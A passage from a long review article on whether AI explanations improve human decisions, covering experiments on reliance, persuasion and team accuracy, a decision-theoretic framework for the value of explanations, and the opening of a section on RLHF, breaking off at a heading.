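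The paper also says that these explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in its results, that share was highest, at 47.3%, when participants saw only the answer, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% with every kind of explanation. A footnote attributes the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups came from the same population.

The bias values support the narrower claim that only one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuaded people as well as informing them, though the pattern may not be real. Both helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but also made them more willing to accept answers in general. Arguments for and against were associated with a similar gain in discrimination and almost no change in willingness.

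The sample is too small to establish that pattern. The paper compares each condition with the one that gives arguments for and against, and never tests one-sided explanations against the answer alone. In a rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent, the difference in discrimination between those two groups is 9.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +29. The data are therefore consistent with a substantial gain, no gain or a modest loss. An experiment would need nearly 200 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 9.8 points.

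Of the paper's 12 tests of accuracy and acceptance, two were significant. People judged answers more accurately when they saw arguments for and against than when they saw the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than when they saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Both results come from regressions that allow for differences between participants and between problems. The paper's simpler estimates for the same comparisons are compatible with no difference. For accuracy, the gap is 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Allowing for differences between participants and problems usually widens the intervals, but here it narrowed them, so the two p-values deserve some caution. There was no sign that arguments for and against led to more accurate judgments than reasoning traces did (p = 0.933).

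### Why ratings mislead

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the paired arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model than the answers did, so they could not have been a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached those answers. The reasoning traces led to judgments at least as accurate as any others, even though participants rated them lowest.

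We can also calculate from the paper's percentages that participants called the one-sided explanation helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. A developer who selected explanations by these ratings would learn almost nothing about which answers were right. For reasoning traces, the figures were 62 and 51.

Participants' ratings of the traces mostly matched whether they accepted the answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers and 43 of 51 wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and 11 of 49 wrong ones. It is unclear which caused which, because participants rated the trace after giving their verdict, and someone who had just rejected an answer might call its trace unhelpful as a result.

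Two earlier papers by Buçinca and colleagues found a similar mismatch in other tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), people's ratings of a system did not predict how well they made decisions with it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested designs that force people to think before accepting the AI's advice. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. Choosing among these designs by user satisfaction would therefore tend to rule out the most effective ones.

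### AI models as stand-ins for participants

Experiments large enough to measure discrimination are expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing participants with AI models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave adapted versions of five human studies to 14 models that process both text and images. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, to test whether the models' results ranked the kinds of explanation in the same order as the human results.

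One of the five studies was about reliance on AI advice. The models classified census records without advice, with advice and a feature attribution, or with advice and two similar past cases. People had been most accurate with similar cases and least accurate with feature attribution. The results of all 14 models correlated positively with this order, and for eight the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero.

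That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of them correlate positively with the human one. Only four models reproduced the human order exactly, and nine swapped two neighboring conditions, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the human ranking, which comes from a limited sample too. On a second reliance task, which used short biographies, the models did so well without help that advice could hardly improve their accuracy. Kenny and colleagues moved that task to an appendix.

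Kenny and colleagues also explain when a ranking should carry over from models to people. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be the average human scores with two explanations, and εᵢ and εⱼ the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The model ranks the two explanations correctly whenever |εᵢ − εⱼ| is smaller than |μᵢ − μⱼ|, so it can score much higher than people and still get the order right if it is off by a similar amount for both explanations. But people's scores with two explanations often differ by only a few points, and then even a small difference between the model's errors can reverse the order. They therefore recommend using models to compare very different kinds of explanation before a human study, and do not expect models to replace user testing.

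The reliance test has a more basic limitation for separating information from persuasion. It measured only accuracy, and no condition gave advice without an explanation. A model could therefore match the human ranking and still accept far more or far fewer wrong recommendations than people do. Such a mismatch is plausible because, in the experiment by Palta and colleagues, the arguments for right answers moved people's ratings and the models' ratings in opposite directions.

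## What experiments show about explanations and team accuracy

Several experiments published before 2021 seemed to show that explanations make human-AI teams more accurate. Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of them, on tasks from spotting fake hotel reviews to estimating house prices. They reported that the AI alone would have done better than the team in all eight, so the explanations may have helped only by making people follow the AI more often. They therefore ran an experiment in which people would gain nothing by following the AI blindly.

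### An AI about as accurate as its users

The researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: classifying beer reviews, classifying book reviews, and answering logic questions from the law school admission test. They picked items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI classified 84% of both kinds of review correctly, while unaided people in a pilot study got 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews right. On the logic questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task. Each person judged 50 reviews or answered 20 questions, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

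Some participants worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, expressed as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation, in one of three forms:

- an explanation of the recommended answer only;
- an explanation of the recommended answer and of the runner-up;
- an "adaptive" explanation, which covered the runner-up only when the AI's confidence was low.

For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words that LIME selected or, in one version, phrases a researcher picked by hand. For the logic questions, a researcher condensed a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote matching arguments for the wrong ones.

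With only the recommendation and the confidence score, teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84% and the team 89%. No form of explanation significantly improved on that. When highlights supported the recommended answer, team accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts their effect between a loss of about 2.5 percentage points and a gain of about 0.5, which almost rules out a worthwhile benefit on this task. Hand-picked highlights did not make people significantly more accurate than LIME's, although more people called them useful (53% against 38% for beer reviews).

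The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people easily spotted the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to distrust it. In a sample of participants' comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for logic questions.

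The confidence score may have left little for explanations to add. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Adaptive explanations made people disagree with the AI more often on those 25 reviews. But the AI was still right on 18 of them, so disagreeing with it indiscriminately would have caused more mistakes than it corrected.

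### Averages over many experiments

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) found no significant benefit from adding explanations to an AI's predictions, even when the predictions came without a confidence score. In the experiment, 300 people predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw a rule naming the features that were enough to produce that prediction. On the income task, where the AI was about 84% accurate, its predictions helped, but adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was about 69% accurate, neither helped. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those had seen no explanation. With 50 people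 per group, the experiment could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. On average, human-AI teams performed 0.64 better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Whether the AI's output included explanations made no significant difference to either result.

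The data that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed don't really justify their conclusion that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations. Their analysis compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and the two groups may differ in many other ways. It also averages over all kinds of explanation, so the effects of good and bad ones could cancel out. They had too few studies to test, for example, whether explanations work better with some types of AI than with others.

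Whether people or the AI were more accurate alone mattered far more. When people were more accurate, the team beat both partners by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was, the team fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment in the analysis, the AI was 73% accurate on both hotel reviews and bird photographs. People alone got 55% of the reviews right and the team got 69%, while on the birds people alone got 81% right and the team got 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The kind of task also mattered. On average, teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options, but not when creating something such as a text or an image.

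The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026, this had yielded 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone (by 0.53) and fell short of the better partner (by 0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The researchers call this result exploratory because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. It also does not show whether people had become better at spotting mistakes.

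### Making explanations more persuasive

If explanations mostly persuade, more persuasive ones might do more damage. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half judged from census records whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course. The language model GPT-4o predicted the answers and was right about 74% of the time for incomes and 68% for students. One group saw only the predictions. Each of the other three groups also saw explanations written by GPT-4o in one style: neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

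The researchers predicted in their preregistration that accuracy would fall as the explanations became more persuasive, and that people would follow the AI more often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). The style of explanation did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), but not in the expected order. The only two groups that differed significantly were those who saw neutral explanations and those who saw only the AI's prediction, with the first group following the AI more often. The extremely persuasive style seemed to have less effect than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

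People followed a fairly accurate AI more often without becoming measurably more accurate, which would be expected if the explanations persuaded them without informing them. By the team accuracy formula, if the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting both its right and wrong recommendations five percentage points more often raises accuracy by only two points, which is usually too small a gain to detect in an experiment of this size.

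Marusich and colleagues also ran analyses they had not registered in advance, which point the same way but are weak evidence. People followed the AI's right predictions more often than its wrong ones, and in a graph this gap looks smaller for the groups that saw explanations, but the researchers report no statistical test of it. Of the 160 people who saw a persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, 37 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 49 of the 160 who saw a neutral explanation or none, a difference that could be due to chance.

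A study with more experienced users, described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), found a similar pattern. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 evaluators to screen real entries to a social-impact competition. AI recommendations without explanations brought the evaluators' decisions closer to those of an expert panel. Adding written explanations made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. The explanations mainly made evaluators more likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, so they rejected more entries that the panel would have kept. A single acceptance rate for all wrong recommendations would have hidden this difference between recommendations to reject and recommendations to keep.

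### Sources and contradictions

Language models usually add supporting details to an answer without being asked, and many now add links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants looked for sources to verify what they read and treated contradictions as a warning sign.

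The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely more on right answers, though less so than explanations did, and rely less on wrong ones. Both additions made people more confident in their final answers, so the researchers could not have detected the different effects on wrong answers by measuring confidence alone.

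People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. The evidence is limited, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. Kim and colleagues also didn't insert the contradictions themselves, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But if the finding holds, a developer who removes contradictions from a model's explanations without correcting its answers would take away a cue that helps people resist wrong answers.

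### Agreement that proves nothing

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports one of the few experiments in which explanations significantly raised accuracy. The 240 participants judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable. The AI, GPT-5.1, gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. Half of each group also saw written explanations. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

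| Shown to participants | Right verdicts accepted (h) | Wrong verdicts accepted (f) | h − f (points) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

Accuracy rose by five points from the first row to the last, but discrimination hardly changed. Even the best group was eight points less accurate than the AI, so these participants would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

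The separate verdicts also misled people. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was correct 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, but people treated agreement as evidence that the AI was right. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and of incorrect ones from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

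Across all the cars, people who saw the separate verdicts accepted correct overall verdicts 4.9 points more often and wrong ones 6.1 points more often. If people always responded this way, showing separate verdicts would raise accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 55% of the time and lower it with a less accurate one.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the clearest success for explanations. They tested university students in three experiments, two with visual puzzles and one with law school admission questions. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes that follows hidden rules, and the solver chooses the missing panel from eight options.

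In the first experiment, 27 students solved each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. They could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

The second experiment divided 100 students into five groups and used ten puzzles, of which the AI got six right. Students working alone solved 24.6%. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heat map, or the AI's estimated probability for each option. They solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant difference between them. Students with written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes and those with probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the differences between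 the groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). An earlier abstract by Cohen, Feng and Bloch stated that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors on these puzzles, but the revised paper no longer makes that claim.

The results for the logic questions were very different. This time there were 80 students in four groups, and ChatGPT-5 was again right on six of the ten questions.

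| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students accepted right answers 27 percentage points more often, and corrected wrong ones 20 points more often, when they saw ChatGPT-5's explanations than when they saw only the answer. Explanations that only persuade could not do both. Team accuracy was well above the AI's 60%, although students still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

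The experiment had only 20 students per group, and its results on correcting mistakes depend on four questions. No group answered the questions alone, so we cannot tell whether the best group achieved complementary performance. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, one of which is probably a copying error. Still, a 24-point gap in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance.

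### Why explanations help in some experiments

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than puzzles, because readers have to translate a puzzle's explanation back into shapes. They add that their experiments cannot establish this, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, and it had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers sometimes supplied the counts. The explanations for the verbal problems came from ChatGPT-5, a later model, which was working with text.

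The type of task cannot fully explain the difference, because Bansal and colleagues also used law school admission questions and found no benefit. Their comparison was stricter because it included the AI's confidence, but the explanations themselves probably mattered more. A researcher had written the arguments for wrong answers to match the tone and length of those for right answers, so readers had few clues to tell them apart. Cohen and colleagues gave these same expert explanations to one group, which was only seven points more accurate than the group that saw just the answer. ChatGPT-5's explanations for its own wrong answers may have contained gaps that a careful reader could find, much like the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

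A reader also needs something to check the explanation against. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of the argument with the text. The exam problems that Palod and colleagues used are similar, and explanations seemed to help there too, though the sample was small. But nothing in a census record shows whether a plausible story about someone's income is true, and few car buyers can verify a price from an argument about mileage. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people had to look outside the explanation to check answers to factual questions, which may be why sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and explanations did not. Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. Marusich and colleagues cite this finding as a sign that results may depend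 on the task.

For explanations to raise accuracy, teams must also have room to improve, and users must be able to correct the AI's mistakes. On beer reviews, teams were already 89% accurate without explanations, and reading the review was about as easy as checking the highlights. The visual puzzles left far more room for improvement, but students working alone solved only a quarter of them. A student who correctly rejected the AI's answer still had to find the right one among the seven other panels.

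## The value of an explanation for a decision

Researchers can estimate how much a team could improve before they recruit any participants. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues do this with decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. They treat an explanation as information for a specified task, and estimate how much it could improve decisions by comparing real users with an imaginary user who makes perfect use of all the available information.

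### Actions, states and signals

Guo and colleagues use the example of a physician deciding whether a patient needs an invasive biopsy. The physician has two *actions*, to order the biopsy or not. The patient is in one of two *states*, with the disease or without it, and the physician doesn't know which. A *utility function* scores each combination of action and state. In this example, ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering it scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1, in either state. The *signals* are whatever the physician can see before deciding, such as the radiograph, the AI's prediction and the explanation.

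The imaginary user is a *rational agent* who knows how often each combination of signals and states occurs. After seeing particular signals v, the agent works out the probability of each state and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For the biopsy, that means ordering one whenever the probability of disease is above ε. The agent's average score with signals V is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

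where u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s. Without signals, the agent has to treat every patient alike, and the best way of doing so scores R(∅). The *value of information* of V is the difference R(V) − R(∅). Nobody who sees only V can average more than R(V), however they reason. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also measures information by its best possible use, and notes that people may score lower because they misread an AI's recommendations or give them too much or too little weight.

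Suppose that ε is 0.5 and 100 patients differ only in two findings on their radiographs, an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs.

| Findings | Patients | With the disease | Best action | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | 28 | Biopsy | 28 |
| Enlarged heart only | 20 | 5 | No biopsy | 10 |
| Fluid only | 20 | 5 | No biopsy | 10 |
| Neither | 30 | 1 | No biopsy | 15 |

A rational agent who sees no radiographs does best by never ordering a biopsy, which scores 0.50 per patient, compared with 0.39 for ordering one for everybody. An agent who sees the radiographs scores 0.63 by ordering a biopsy only for patients with both findings. The radiographs' value of information is therefore 0.13.

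In this example, an AI recommends a biopsy for anyone with fluid or an enlarged heart. It explains the recommendation by naming the finding that counted most, which is fluid whenever it is present. An agent who sees only the recommendations scores 0.53, and one who also sees the explanations scores 0.58. But an agent who has the radiographs scores 0.63 with or without the AI's recommendations and explanations.

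### Why a rational agent gains nothing

The last result holds in general. Guo and colleagues prove that if x is the case, ŷ the AI's prediction and z an explanation computed from the two, then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The case and the prediction together determine the explanation. Once the agent has both, seeing the explanation doesn't change the probability of any state, so the agent makes the same choice and gets the same score. In the example, an agent who has already seen the fluid learns nothing when the AI names it. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal without adding information about the state cannot make it more valuable for any decision. By the same reasoning, the prediction is worth nothing to a rational agent who can see everything the AI used.

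The proof assumes that the case and the prediction fully determine the explanation. Some methods, such as LIME, also involve randomness, but the result still holds as long as the randomness is unrelated to the disease. The result fails if the explanation uses information the user cannot see. For example, if the AI has laboratory results that the doctor lacks, an explanation that mentions them gives the doctor new information.

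The rational agent differs from a real doctor mainly because it is assumed to know already how every finding relates to the disease. A doctor may learn some medicine from seeing a similar past case and its outcome, but the agent already knows these relationships. So the proof shows that an explanation of this kind can help only people who haven't extracted all the useful information from the case.

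Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of people whom such an explanation could help. The first perceives the case imperfectly, like a doctor who overlooks faint fluid on a radiograph, and benefits if the explanation is easier to interpret than the image. The second judges the probabilities correctly but often chooses the wrong action, perhaps for lack of time. This person can use the explanation to check whether the AI is right and defer to the AI when it is.

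Someone who knows nothing about how the findings or the AI's predictions relate to the disease has no basis for assessing an explanation. They need direct information about whether the disease is present, such as the probability that the AI is right. In the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as part of explainable AI.

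### Three values

The *theoretical value* of an explanation is R(x) − R(∅), or 0.13 in the example. This is the most anyone could gain by using the information in each case perfectly instead of treating all patients alike. It is the same for every explanation method because it is "a property of the task", as Hullman puts it in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*. If it is small, the task is a poor test of any explanation.

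To compare methods, Guo and colleagues split this value into what the user can get from the explanation alone, R(z) − R(∅), and what the user still has to get from the case, R(x) − R(z). In the example, these are 0.08 and 0.05.

The *human-complementary value* is the value that remains after subtracting the value of the information people already use. Researchers collect the decisions d that people make without the explanation, show the rational agent only those decisions, and calculate R(x) − R(d). Suppose a doctor ignores the AI's unexplained recommendations, notices only enlarged hearts, and orders a biopsy for every patient who has one. The doctor scores 0.58, and a rational agent who saw only the doctor's decisions could do no better, so the human-complementary value is 0.05.

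R(d) can be higher than people's actual score because the agent can reinterpret their decisions. If a doctor were wrong more often than right, the agent would do the opposite of what the doctor chose. An explanation that corrected such a doctor could therefore improve decisions by more than the human-complementary value.

The *behavioral value* is the causal effect of the explanation on real users. Researchers measure it in a randomized trial as the average score with the explanation minus the average score without it. If the explanation leads the doctor in the example to look for fluid and order a biopsy only when both findings are present, the score rises to 0.63 and the behavioral value is +0.05. If it instead persuades the doctor to accept every recommendation, the score falls to 0.53 and the behavioral value is −0.05. The theoretical and human-complementary values are the same in both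 cases, so researchers need a trial to find out which effect an explanation has.

Guo and colleagues point out that the behavioral value can exceed the theoretical value when people without the explanation do worse than they would by always choosing the single best action. They regard this as a sign of a badly designed task, since telling participants how common each state is could also have improved their decisions.

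### The biopsy example with hospital records

Guo and colleagues also applied the biopsy example to real chest radiographs, with ε set at 0.5. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they identified from two kinds of blood test. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without signals. They tested four kinds of explanation for an AI's predictions. By themselves, similar past cases revealed more about the disease than LIME or SHAP, but all four revealed far less than the full case.

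The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the doctors' decisions contained almost no useful information by themselves. But none of these doctors had been asked about a biopsy. Guo and colleagues inferred their decisions by applying fixed rules to eight kinds of finding in the radiologists' reports, and the rules may have discarded much of what the radiologists knew. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed reports from the same database and found that the reports and the AI's predictions each contained useful information that the other lacked.

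### Two earlier experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues then calculated the values for two published experiments. The first was the study of fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier, from Lai and Tan's (2018) *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine, with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time. Each version of the task had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews. The second experiment was the study of beer and book reviews by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations had helped people no more than the AI's confidence score did.

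On the hotel reviews, all three kinds of explanation raised accuracy. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised it by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). On the beer and book reviews, the effects of four kinds of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

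Guo and colleagues argue that researchers could have predicted the second result. Almost none of the explanations for beer and book reviews contained information that participants' decisions lacked. On the hotel reviews, people judged poorly without explanations, and both the real highlights and the similar reviews contained a moderate amount of information missing from their decisions.

This argument doesn't explain why accuracy rose by 7 points with random highlights. Words picked at random should reveal little that participants didn't already know, so the same test would have predicted little benefit. Another difference between the experiments can explain both results. On hotel reviews, participants who saw the AI's answers without explanations were right only 61.9% of the time, far less often than the AI, so accepting more of its answers was bound to help. On beer and book reviews, teams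 were already more accurate than the AI, so accepting more of its answers would have helped little or not at all.

In a simulated safety audit, Guo and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which the user failed to exploit an informative explanation. The task was to decide from a language model's output whether its developers had trained it on toxic comments. The explanations described features of the model's internal activity, extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder. Three features were enough to bring a rational agent close to the best possible score, but the actual judge became only 2 percentage points more accurate with three features and 4 points with five. Because the judge was another language model standing in for a person, the result may not apply to human auditors.

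### What the random highlights imply

Lai and Tan's figures allow an estimate of how much of the improvement came from accepting more answers. People who saw the real highlights accepted 78.7% of the AI's answers and were right 72.5% of the time. Someone who accepted the same share without any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would have been right 0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 71.2% of the time. So at least nine of the 10.6 points gained over the group without explanations came from accepting more answers. (This assumes that the group without explanations was no worse than chance at choosing which answers to accept, and Lai and Tan report that it was slightly better.)

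The result for random highlights is similar. People accepted 73.4% of the AI's answers and were right about 69% of the time. Accepting the same share of answers at random would have made them right 67.3% of the time. With either kind of highlight, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones added only one or two percentage points to their accuracy.

Lai and Tan see the higher acceptance rate with real highlights (p < 0.001) as evidence that people got valuable information from them beyond a placebo effect. But the higher rate could also mean that sensible-looking highlights are more persuasive than random ones. In Lai and Tan's results, people accepted right answers significantly more often than wrong ones when the highlights were random (p = 0.015), but not when they were real.

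Other conditions in the experiment also suggest persuasion. A statement that the AI was about 87% accurate contains no information about any particular review, yet it raised people's accuracy to 74.6%, slightly more than any explanation did. Even a false statement that the AI was only 50% accurate made people follow the AI more often than they did with no statement.

The random highlights were useful by the definition of behavioral value, because they improved decisions on this task, where the AI was usually right. A trial that compares an explanation only with no explanation therefore cannot show whether the explanation's content matters. Researchers can add a group that sees a meaningless explanation to test this.

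### Explaining what people miss

People who see an AI's predictions may leave much of the information in them unused. Guo, Wu and colleagues showed this with data from an experiment in which 5,524 people tried to spot deepfakes, videos that AI has manipulated. They calculated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, people's own judgments about 15%, and people's judgments with the AI's help only about 30%.

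Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore designed a version of SHAP that highlights what people miss. It shows how much each feature contributed to the value that the AI's prediction adds to people's decisions, R(d, ŷ) − R(d), rather than to the prediction itself. Calculating this requires a sample of decisions that people made without the AI.

The researchers tested the method in a preregistered trial with 421 Americans, who estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features and then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. They disguised two of the features as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so the AI could use them but participants could hardly interpret them. Without an explanation, the AI's predictions reduced participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points. The reduction was 5.88 points with SHAP scores, and 6.94 points when the researchers also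 highlighted the features that supplied information participants were missing.

The gain of about one point is evidence that the human-complementary value can guide the design of explanations, but the researchers built the missing information into the task and call the trial a proof of concept. Persuasion may also explain part of the gain. The researchers told participants in an on-screen note that the highlights marked features from which the model got a significant amount of "human-complementary information", which gave participants a reason to move closer to the model's prediction whether or not it was good. The researchers report the average drop in error, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from persuasion.

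### What the calculations require

Researchers can calculate these values only for cases where they know the true state. In the hospital records, those cases were patients with blood test results. Doctors tend to order such tests when they already suspect heart trouble, so the value of a radiograph could be quite different for other patients.

The choice of utilities can also change whether an explanation improves decisions. Suppose that ε in the worked example is 0.2 instead of 0.5, so that a biopsy is worthwhile at a lower risk. The doctor who orders a biopsy for every enlarged heart now scores 0.43. If the explanation leads the doctor to order a biopsy only when both findings are present, the score falls to 0.42. If it persuades the doctor to accept every recommendation, the score rises to 0.44. This sensitivity can mislead researchers because, as Hullman notes, they often give participants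 one scoring rule, or none, and then analyze the results with a different one.

When the utilities are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for every threshold at which a person might switch between two actions and reporting the lowest value. That value will often be zero. In the worked example, a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk is above 3% will order one for all 100 patients, whatever the radiographs show. The method is more helpful for comparing two explanations, because if one scores at least as high as the other at every threshold, it is at least as informative for any decision that depends on the same two states.

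Images and long texts cause a further difficulty. No two radiographs are identical, so a rational agent who knew the outcome for each image in the data would score perfectly. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues sort similar images into at most 100 groups and tell the agent only which group an image belongs to. But a radiologist who sees the image itself may notice details that the grouping hides, and could then beat the agent's score, which is supposed to be the maximum. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that trials also show participants the simplified signals, which is hardly practical with radiologists.

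The estimated maximum can also be too high. On the hotel reviews, participants' decisions without explanations were worth about 0.1, which Guo and colleagues put at a fifth of the theoretical value. This would mean that a rational agent could identify almost every fake review from its text, although the AI managed only 87%. Rounding may explain part of the discrepancy. The researchers also try many groupings and keep the one with the highest score, which probably inflates the estimate.

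A physician may also know things missing from the data. To test this, Guo and colleagues give the rational agent the physician's decisions along with the AI's inputs. If the agent's score improves, the physician knew something the inputs didn't include, and the higher score becomes the new maximum. That maximum may still be too low, because a yes-or-no decision reveals only part of what the physician noticed.

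Finally, people may want explanations for reasons other than improving decisions. One reader of Hullman's blog post argued that radiologists who are responsible for their diagnoses may reasonably refuse to use an unexplained AI, even one that is more accurate than they are. Explanations could then lead more radiologists to use such tools.

Another reader imagined an AI counselor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the physics department mistreats women, she might enroll out of indignation. Her decision would be worse by the counselor's measure, but she would have learned from the explanation something she cares about that the measure leaves out. Hullman agreed that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases in which researchers may have specified the decision problem wrongly.

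## What happens when explanations are trained for approval

Developers usually train language models on whether people approve of their output, not on whether it improves anyone's decisions. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate a sample of the model's outputs or choose the better of two. Another model, called the reward model, then learns to predict those judgments. Finally, the language model generates many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When each output contains an answer and an explanation, this process shapes both.

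### Three rewards

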